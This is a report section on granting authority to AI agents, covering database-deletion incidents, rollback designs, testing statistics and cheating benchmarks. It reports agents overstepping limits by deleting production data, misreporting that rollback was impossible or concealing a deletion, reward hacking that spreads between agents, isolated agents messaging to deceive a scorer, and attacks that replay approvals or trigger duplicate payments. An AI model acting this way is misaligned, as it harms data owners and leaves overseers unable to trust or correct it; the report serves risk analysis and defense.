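In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a service for building apps. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The freeze didn't remove the agent's ability to write to the live database, so in practice the agent had full delegation.

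The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and re-entered records by hand before discovering that rollback worked, rolling back would have erased them, because Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint.

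SFist (2025) reports that Replit called the agent's claim a hallucination and began separating development databases from live ones. Replit now restores an app's development database together with its code and offers scheduled backups on several plans.

The second loss was harder to repair. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and attached backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It deleted a storage volume to fix this, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for one.

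Nobody decided on this deletion, so the agent was again acting under full delegation, whatever approvals PocketOS intended for staging work. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the cloud provider, Railway, let a single call delete a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent had found an access token that worked across environments, so PocketOS was wrong to think the agent was confined to staging.

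Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an early entry in an incident database, lists significant data loss, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company eventually got its data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. That article misdates the deletion, so its timing of the recovery may also be unreliable. If the account is right, a copy survived somewhere the agent's token couldn't reach, but PocketOS had been planning its recovery without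 that copy.

### Which actions can be reversed

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them.

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The action leaves the outside world as it was | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Exactly reversible | Another action restores the earlier state | Creating a file, setting a flag |
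| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable, at some cost | Sending an email, booking a ticket |
| Irreversible | No adequate compensation exists, or it costs too much | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

The paper calls the first class "idempotent", which usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. An idempotent action isn't necessarily reversible. Deleting record 42 a second time changes nothing, but the record is still gone.

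An action's class depends on both the command and the surrounding system. Deleting a customer record is exactly reversible if the database only marks it as deleted, and irreversible if the agent erases the sole copy. PocketOS's deletion falls nearer the bottom of the table because of where Railway kept the backups. A company can therefore make an agent's work safer by changing the tools it uses, even if the agent doesn't improve.

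Zhai and colleagues also propose scoring a task by the share of available tools that change nothing or whose changes can be exactly reversed. The score is quick to calculate but can mislead. A task with nine such tools and one for sending email scores 0.9, even if half of the agent's actions are emails.

Software can also check reversibility before an action runs. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that searches for a way to undo each proposed change and scores the change's reversibility from 0 to 1. A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, and the program blocks anything below 0.80. Someone must first write down how to undo the effects of every tool. In simulated customer service for airline, retail and telecoms companies, the check raised average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. The agent that did best on airline tasks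 without the check fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks when the check was added, and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks.

These scores measure only completed tasks, so they would not show any harm the refusals prevented. But a customer who wants a non-refundable ticket needs the agent to do something hard to reverse. Sending such actions to a person seems more sensible than refusing them all. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user to confirm, but they report no comparative results for it.

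### Three methods of rollback

With **checkpoint and restore**, software saves the agent's surroundings at intervals and can return to any saved point. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, describe a system that does this for files, running programs and remote databases. It takes a checkpoint as follows:

1. It waits for unfinished tool calls to end and holds back new ones.
2. It freezes the agent's sandbox and saves the files and program memory, copying only what has changed since the last checkpoint where it can.
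3. It notes the current position in a log of the agent's calls to remote services.
4. It lets the sandbox resume.

To restore a saved state, Planarian stops the sandbox, reverses the remote changes made since the save, and puts back the saved files and programs. It then notifies the agent of what happened, because the agent's conversation would otherwise still describe files that no longer exist.

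With **staged commits**, the real files don't change until a person accepts the work. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS this way. The agent sees what looks like an ordinary file system, but every edit goes into separate storage, and a journal records each creation, deletion and renaming. After each command, the agent can see what changed and return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the net result, and only the user can commit or discard it. This is a form of batched approval that protects the original files only until the user commits the changes.

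Many programmers rely on Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files, for the same purpose. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git doesn't track files outside the project or those the user has told it to ignore, which often include the most sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

**Compensating actions** undo changes in systems that can't simply be restored to an earlier state. Before an agent changes rows in a database, Planarian saves their old values. It saves them in the same transaction as the change, so neither can happen without the other. If the agent adds rows, Planarian records which ones to delete. To roll back, it applies these records in reverse order.

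The order in which compensating actions run matters. Suppose an agent raises a price from $10 to $12 and later to $15. The compensating action for the first change sets the price to $10, and the one for the second sets it to $12. Running them in reverse order restores the price to $10, while running them in the original order leaves it at $12.

Planarian rejects any remote request it can't compensate, so a company would have to send such requests to a person or handle them elsewhere. The prototype supports only database commands. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on. If a customer updates their phone number after the agent has edited their record, restoring the old row could erase the new number.

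Someone also has to choose how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues recommend returning to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, this worked about as well as starting again and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. This rule is harder to apply when nobody has located the mistake. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, errors usually entered early, so a checkpoint from just before the visible failure would often already contain the error.

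### How a restored agent can pay twice

An agent's memory is easy to restore because it is only text, but restoring it doesn't change other organisations' records. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequences using a payment as an example.

A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a unique reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to its last checkpoint, which was saved before the transfer.

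| Moment | Agent's memory | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Must pay Bob $500 | No payment |
| After the transfer | Has paid, reference A | $500, reference A |
| After the crash and restore | Must pay Bob $500 | $500, reference A |
| After the retry | Has paid, reference B | $500, reference A, and $500, reference B |

Banks and other services already guard against accidental repeats. If an ordinary program retries a payment with the same reference, the bank recognises it and doesn't pay again. But a language model writes the request from scratch and may invent a new reference, in which case the bank treats the retry as a second legitimate payment. Bob can then collect another $500 each time he crashes the agent.

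Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause a duplicate payment, using Claude Code's restore feature, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without one did. The test was small and used only one model, but the restore was clearly the cause. They also found reports of related problems, such as repeated tool calls and resent emails, in 12 agent frameworks.

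The simplest remedy is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, create the reference number from the invoice, store it outside the checkpoint, and attach it to every retry. Developers can also require the agent to check the bank's records before it pays. Zheng and colleagues propose a more general system that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a model compares each new call with the log and returns the old result if both calls are for the same payment. They haven't built the system yet, and the model could make mistakes when it compares calls.

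Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also revive a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use code. The agent deletes the data, and an employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the code again and no memory of using it, so the employee can direct it to delete somebody else's data. This worked in both of the researchers' attempts against a server that checked only whether the code was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used codes. A company that combines approvals with rollback needs such a list, stored where a rollback can't alter it.

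### Leaked secrets and sent messages

Rollback can restore the company's own files and databases to an earlier state, but it cannot retrieve a leaked password or a sent email, because someone else already has a copy.

The company can still compensate. It can replace a leaked password to prevent further use, but this doesn't return anything an attacker has already taken. It can't replace a customer's leaked medical history. It can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may have acted on the first message or may never read the second.

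Leaks made up 17% of the incidents and attacks in Zhong and colleagues' study. They are hard to notice, whereas a user can see that a deleted folder is missing. The cases where the affected user never found out typically involved silent theft of credentials.

Restoring a backup carelessly can even undo the compensation. Zheng and colleagues cite a fault report about Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use access code reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot. If a company replaces a leaked password and then restores a backup of the system that checks passwords, the leaked password could start working again.

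These actions therefore need a control that works before they happen. YoloFS, for example, asks the user before an agent reads anything in their home directory, where login keys are usually stored. For email, the software can hold each message in an outbox for an hour. The company can fully undo the action by deleting the message during that hour, but can only apologise after it is sent.

### Tests of recovery systems

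*STRATUS*, described by Kang and colleagues, is a group of cooperating agents that repair faults in cloud services. It makes repairs in limited batches and decides whether to keep each batch by scoring how severe the fault is. If it abandons a batch, an undo agent reverses it using a list of the executed actions. This is meant to ensure that a failed repair never leaves the service worse off. On two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench, *STRATUS* had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier repair agents. However, the protection depends on what the score measures. If a repair brings a website back but loses some orders, a score based on whether the website responds would count it as an improvement.

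*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results. The system saves the agent's conversation and working files each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write itself a note about what went wrong, and continue from there.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. Agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8% of the tasks, while agents that could only continue from their current state completed 62.2%. In a separate test, they gave 50 failed runs a second chance. Rewinding rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for continuing.

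They also removed one part of the system at a time:

| What the agent could do when stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restore files and conversation, with a note | 87.8% |
| Restore files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Restore files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |
| Restore conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than not rewinding at all. The agent's memory no longer matched the files, which is a smaller version of the payment problem.

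The tasks suited rewinding because an automatic check showed the agent the first error after each failed submission, and many tasks included operations that are hard to reverse by ordinary means. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that other researchers wrote, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also can't undo anything outside the agent's working folder, such as a network request. Its evaluation measures only the finished work, so a run that leaked a password along the way could still count as a success.

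Zhong and colleagues tested repair more directly with YoloFS, giving agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in staging, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

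The tests of Planarian mainly measure how much time checkpoints add. Taking a checkpoint after every tool call added 1% to the completion time of nine system administration tasks and less than 3% to that of 16 software build and configuration tasks. With database changes included, the extra time on 50 tasks was 3%. The added time is small largely because Planarian makes checkpoints while the model is generating its next step. Guo and colleagues also report that an agent playing *Mario* scored 15 times higher when it could go back and retry. These results remove one reason for not taking checkpoints, but the paper doesn't report how often Planarian restores a damaged system correctly.

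Restoring an earlier state also doesn't correct the reasoning that led to the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Research on rollback is still sparse. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct an agent's memory, while others reverse a half-finished job or an effect on an outside system. Ding and colleagues consider reversing outside effects the rarest. The survey covers research rather than products and doesn't claim to be a complete census, so it can't show what share of deployed agents have rollback.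 A buyer who sees "rollback" in a product description should ask which of these the product offers.

### The recovery each grade needs

A snapshot is useful only if it is older than the error and still exists when somebody notices. The company therefore has to keep snapshots for at least as long as people take to notice an error, trace its cause and decide to restore. That time differs between the grades:

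| Grade | When people are likely to notice an error | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Soon after the action, if the approver looks at the result | The state before each approved change, until somebody has checked the work |
| Batched approval | At review, or after the batch takes effect | The originals, for some time after release |
| Supervisory veto | During the delay, or partway through the run | The state before the run, and a list of completed actions |
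| Full delegation | At the next report, or when an outsider complains | Old data for longer than the longest likely delay |

Under per-action approval, the user is already at the screen, as many of the people in Zhong and colleagues' reports presumably were, whereas under full delegation the first person to notice a mistake may be a customer. In the customer clean-up, some of the sixty customers might discover the mistake only when they next place an order, perhaps months later. Marking their records as deleted and erasing them after six months would be cheaper than keeping six months of full backups, and the company could restore the sixty records without disturbing anyone else's.

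A supervisor who interrupts a run may leave a job half done. If the supervisor stops the agent at customer 300, the company needs to know exactly which records the agent has deleted and which emails it has sent. Without a list of these actions, the company must compare two versions of the database or restore everything.

At every grade, the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to delete or overwrite its own backups. This applies even when a person approves each action, because approvers miss dangerous commands and a single approved command can do a great deal of damage. PocketOS lost its recent backups because they were on the volume that the agent deleted, and the agent's token let it delete them. A backup in a separate account, with a login that the agent couldn't find, would have survived.

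The company should also rehearse rollback. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure and lists what a restore may require besides the data, such as earlier settings and matching versions of the agent's tools. It also recommends that operators identify irreversible effects before they enable a change, and control those effects more strictly.

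A useful rehearsal starts from the loss the company fears. For example, staff could assume that the agent has deleted the production volume and try to rebuild the service elsewhere from what remains. At PocketOS, this would have revealed that losing the volume also meant losing the recent backups, and it would have given an estimate of how long the outage would last. Lemkin could have learned that Replit's rollback worked from a five-minute trial on a test database, without asking the agent.

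The rehearsal should restore the agent as well as the data. Staff can then let the agent continue against simulated outside services and count the duplicate payments and emails it sends. If there are any, the company needs to fix its handling of retries before letting software restore an agent automatically. Until then, a person should check what the agent has already done before restarting it, which under full delegation requires having someone on call.

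## How much testing supports a wider grant of authority

A company that wants to stop approving its agent's actions usually has a record of thousands of actions with no known harm. A short calculation gives the strongest claim that such a record can support.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose that every action has the same chance f of being harmful, whatever happened before it. The chance that n actions in a row are all harmless is then (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper limit on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

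(1 − f)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f. This gives:

upper limit on f ≈ 3 / n

To show that fewer than 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the company needs about 30,000 test actions with no harmful ones. If one harmful action occurs during the test, the company needs about 47,000 actions in total.

The same record looks weaker when converted to tasks, because errors compound over a task's steps. If a task takes 50 actions, 30,000 actions make up only 600 tasks, so up to 3 / 600 of tasks, or one in 200, could still include a harmful action. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tasks with no harmful action, or 1.5 million actions.

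An agent also has to be much safer than the target to pass reliably. One that does harm once in 30,000 actions is three times safer than the target but has only a 37% chance of completing the 30,000-action test without a failure. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The bound can be combined with the earlier cost model. If approval costs c per action and a harmful action costs L, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth paying for once the harm rate is below c / L. The number of clean actions that would justify dropping approval is therefore:

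n ≈ 3 × L / c

If a review costs $1 and the average loss is $5,000, this comes to 15,000 clean actions. For a $50,000 loss, it is 150,000. If backups reduce the average loss to $550, only 1,650 are needed. A company that couldn't survive a single large loss should require more clean actions.

### Rates too low for road testing

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the policy institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

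Real cars do have crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far they would have to drive if some failures occurred:

| What the test should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The cars are 20% safer than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

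The last row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting this. The 100-car fleet would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as fixed, although it had fallen by more than a third since 1994.

Ten years later, Waymo's cars had driven almost the distance in the first row. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Together with Waymo's estimate of an 82% reduction, this implies about 185 injury crashes. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20%, so Waymo can now measure its injury crash rate fairly well.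 Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take more than 30 times the distance, and even more if its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

Companies can measure an AI agent's small, frequent mistakes within weeks, but they can't run the agent long enough to measure how often it deletes a production database.

### When the bound fails

The formula applies only to independent trials, but an agent's actions often depend on one another. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. If the company counted every action as a trial, this run would add 96 trials without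 a mistake, so counting whole tasks would be more accurate.

Separate tasks can also share a cause of error. In the customer clean-up, any job involving the reseller's customers could fail in the same way, and 600 error-free jobs that never involved those customers would be no evidence of whether those jobs would fail.

Agents can also copy each other's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A clean record from agents working alone is therefore weak evidence of how agents will behave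 when they share a workspace.

Agents may communicate even when testers try to isolate them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

A record applies only to the kind of work that produced it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) breaks the results down by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Relative to local drivers, the cars crashed 2.7 times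 as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the Phoenix record was a poor forecast for San Francisco.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so an error rate from ordinary work doesn't apply to an attack. In a 2025 contest covered by The Decoder, participants launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. More than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, and every agent failed at least once. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports a similar success rate of 2.8% for a November 2026 contest. Attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 230 tries would have an even chance of breaking that model. Skill also matters, since only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model.

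**Model updates.** After an update, the old record describes a different agent. In Gray Swan's tests of cheating, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Cheating fell in those tests, but a company can't know whether it also fell in its own work until it tests the new model there. An update can also make each failure more harmful. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often. L would then be higher, so the company would need more clean actions than before.

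If an agent can recognise a test and behaves better during one, no number of trials without a failure can establish an upper limit on its failure rate in real use. A company can try to make the test look just like ordinary work, for example by using real jobs, but it can't be sure it has removed every clue.

### What an approval log can establish

An approval log records the harm that approvers noticed. If they catch a share d of harmful actions, harmful actions appear in the log at a rate of d × f, and a log with no harmful actions in it supports only this limit:

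upper limit on f ≈ 3 / (d × n)

Testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment caught 13.6% of the planted commands. With reviewers like them, 30,000 approvals and no detected harm would support an upper limit of 1 in 1,360 on the rate of harm. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 220,000 approvals with no detected harm. Some missed errors are discovered later, when a customer complains or someone finds a file missing, and adding those to the log raises d, the share of errors detected.

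A company can estimate d by planting errors. Suppose it plants 50 harmful requests, in a form that can't do any damage, and its approvers stop 20, for an estimated catch rate of 40%. If approvers also stopped 12 real harmful actions in the same period, the agent probably proposed about 30, and 18 got through. With only 50 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 26% and 55%, so a cautious company would use the lower figure. It should also plant errors that resemble the agent's own, because catch rates vary widely by type of error.

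The same method works for automated monitors. Britain's AI Security Institute used a model to search test records for cheating, then estimated how many cases the model missed by checking it against examples people had found by hand. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case its tool flagged, which removes false alarms but does not find the cases the tool missed.

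A second audit can estimate the total number of harmful actions without planted errors. If the approver finds A harmful actions, an independent auditor finds B, and C appear on both lists, the total is about A × B / C. The auditor found C of the approver's A cases, so the auditor's catch rate is roughly C / A, and dividing B by that rate gives the estimate.

This works only if the two don't tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's experiment provides a check because the true number of dangerous commands was known to be 1,053. The testers refused 143, the automated reviewer blocked 937, and 137 were on both lists. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 978. The testers and reviewer together found 943, so the formula implies that both missed 35, when they had in fact missed 110. The number of missed commands, which is what the company most needs to estimate, was therefore understated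 by a factor of three.

Closer audits can greatly change the measured rate of cheating. The security company Dreadnode audited 1,518 records of AI models attempting a cybersecurity benchmark, one by one, and found that 37.1% of all passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so closer reading can't explain the whole gap.

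Asking an agent about its conduct cannot replace an audit. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### Reliability as well as success

A success rate leaves out much of what a company needs to know before letting an agent act alone. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose 12 measurements in four groups, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

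| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives small changes and faults | Reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tool faults with a 20% probability |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | A confidence rating after each task |
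| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | An AI judge reading the record |

Two agents with the same success rate can differ widely in consistency. One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, averaged over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent that solves every task in 80% of runs has the same success rate but scores 0.36. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but the second might fail at any task on a given run.

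The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (The original τ-bench set had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors.) Over that period, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

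Most models handled tool faults and format changes well, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

The results on confidence matter most for handoffs. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence ratings were closer to their actual success rates. But on GAIA, they were no better than older models at giving higher ratings to their successes than to their failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and gives every task a rating of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help in choosing which tasks to send to a person.

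Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Someone checks an assistant's work before it takes effect, but how much risk this removes depends on the reviewer. If the agent fails ten of 100 tasks, a reviewer who catches 54% of wrong answers, as people did in one of the earlier experiments, lets four or five failures through. A reviewer who catches 13.6% lets through almost nine, which makes the assistant nearly as risky as the autonomous system. Predictability also matters, because an agent that could identify its ten failures beforehand and hand those tasks over might safely do the other 90 alone.

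The study can't establish low failure rates. Even if a model had broken no rule in any of the 26 airline tasks, it might still break one in up to about 11% of such tasks, since five runs of the same task are not five independent trials. The researchers also used only one agent design per benchmark, and models released since mid-2026 may do better. They exclude safety from their overall score so that good averages can't hide a rare disaster. They also suggest minimum scores for an agent to leave a sandboxed pilot, and some proposed standards include promotion rules based on this idea.

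### What 25 scenarios can establish

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of program files deleted a 9.1-gigabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

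The benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to distinguish the models at the top of this table from those at the bottom. A company choosing a model for unattended work has good reason to avoid the last two. The results for the three Gemini models also differ so much that a model's developer is a poor predictor of its results.

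Small differences are much less certain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could plausibly be almost as low as GPT-6.2 Astra's measured score or about as high as Gemini 4 Neon's. If each scenario ran only five times, 0.8% would be a single run out of 125.

The benchmark also can't show that any model is safe enough to act alone, because an agent that never cheated in 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to about 11% of similar ones. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, so the rates may be higher or lower in a company's own work. It pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

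### Sources of evidence compared

No single kind of test covers everything, but each can support part of the case for a wider grant of authority.

| Source | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Comparing models and rejecting bad ones | The failure rate in the company's own work |
| Simulation | Behaviour in rare or dangerous situations | Situations that nobody thought to simulate |
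| Shadow mode | The quality of proposed actions on real work | What happens once the actions take effect |
| Supervised operation | The failure rate in real use, corrected for missed errors | How the agent does when nobody steps in |
| Limited release | Real failures and residual loss, on a small scale | Failures rarer than about 3 / n |

Simulation is the most efficient way to study rare situations. Suppose the database fails during one task in 1,000. The agent would meet about 30 failures in 30,000 ordinary tasks, but a simulator can produce 3,000. If the agent handles all 3,000 safely, it mishandles at most about 1 in 1,000. Database failures would then cause harm in at most about one task in a million, if the simulation is realistic and the estimated rate of database failures is right. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and scenario tests for similar reasons.

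Incident reports can help testers decide what to simulate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, of which 17.2% involve destructive actions. Like the earlier reports of damaged files, these can't give a failure rate.

Shadow mode tests the agent on real jobs without letting its mistakes do harm, but scoring its proposals takes a long time. Judging 30,000 proposed actions at ten seconds each would take 83 hours. A company can save time by automatically comparing the proposals with what employees did, then examining the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. The sample is necessary because the employee and the agent may make the same mistake, as they would if neither knew about the reseller.

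Shadow mode gives weaker evidence about long tasks. Only the employee's steps are carried out, so if the agent proposes a different first step, its second proposal responds to the result of the employee's step rather than its own. The company can score each proposal separately, but it can't see where the agent's whole plan would have led.

**Supervised operation** lets the agent carry out its steps, but when a supervisor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of driverless cars fill this gap in the evidence by working out afterwards whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't taken over. A company can do the same with an agent's stopped runs.

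**Limited release** removes the supervisor while the agent can still do little damage. The clean record can then determine how fast to expand it. If the agent takes N actions a night, its expected loss is at most about N × (3 / n) × L. A company that wants this below a budget B can allow:

N = B × n / (3 × L)

If the budget for expected losses is $50 a night and each harmful action costs $5,000, a record of 3,000 actions without harm supports a limit of ten actions a night, and a record of 30,000 supports 100. The limit grows in proportion to the record. It should shrink after a failure and start over when the model or the kind of work changes.

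### Why enforced limits need less evidence

Some reliability targets are too strict to verify by testing behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that through flight testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. Two independent safeguards can make such targets more practical to verify because their failure rates multiply. If an agent attempts a forbidden deletion at most once in 10,000 actions, and the database wrongly permits at most one such attempt in 1,000, a forbidden deletion happens at most once in ten million actions. Testing the safeguards separately takes about 33,000 trials, compared with 30 million for testing them together.

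Ordinary software limits are often easier to check than an agent's behaviour. If the agent's database account has no permission to erase records, an engineer can inspect the permission and try a few deletions with that account. The same permission applies after a model update, during an attack and whether or not the agent recognises a test.

An instruction doesn't provide this kind of protection. Dreadnode told 22 models not to cheat, and in its strictest version added a list of prohibited behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the instructions made cheating more common in four. Cutting off web access would have enforced the rule against looking up solutions, but it wouldn't have ended all the cheating, because under the stricter instructions models switched from searching the web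 to probing the test's infrastructure.

A limit also has to cover every route to the harm, including stray credentials like the access token at PocketOS. The multiplication above becomes unreliable if the agent searches for a way round the limit, because its attempts will concentrate on whatever the limit fails to block. The company should therefore have someone try to get past the limit, and repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential.

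The company still needs evidence about how the agent behaves within the limit. A database permission can stop the agent from erasing sixty customers' records, but an agent that may send email can still wrongly tell those customers that their accounts are closed. A cap of 100 emails a night limits how many customers receive that message before somebody notices, and holding the emails for an hour makes some of the mistakes recoverable. Both measures reduce L, which reduces the number of clean actions the company needs before it can stop approving each one.

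## Proposed standards and official rules for each grade

A company that has tested its agent must still decide which grade of delegation the results justify. Three proposals from 2026 describe how to decide, and officials in several countries have issued rules or advice that limit the choice. None of these sets a maximum failure rate for the agent or a minimum catch rate for its reviewers.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

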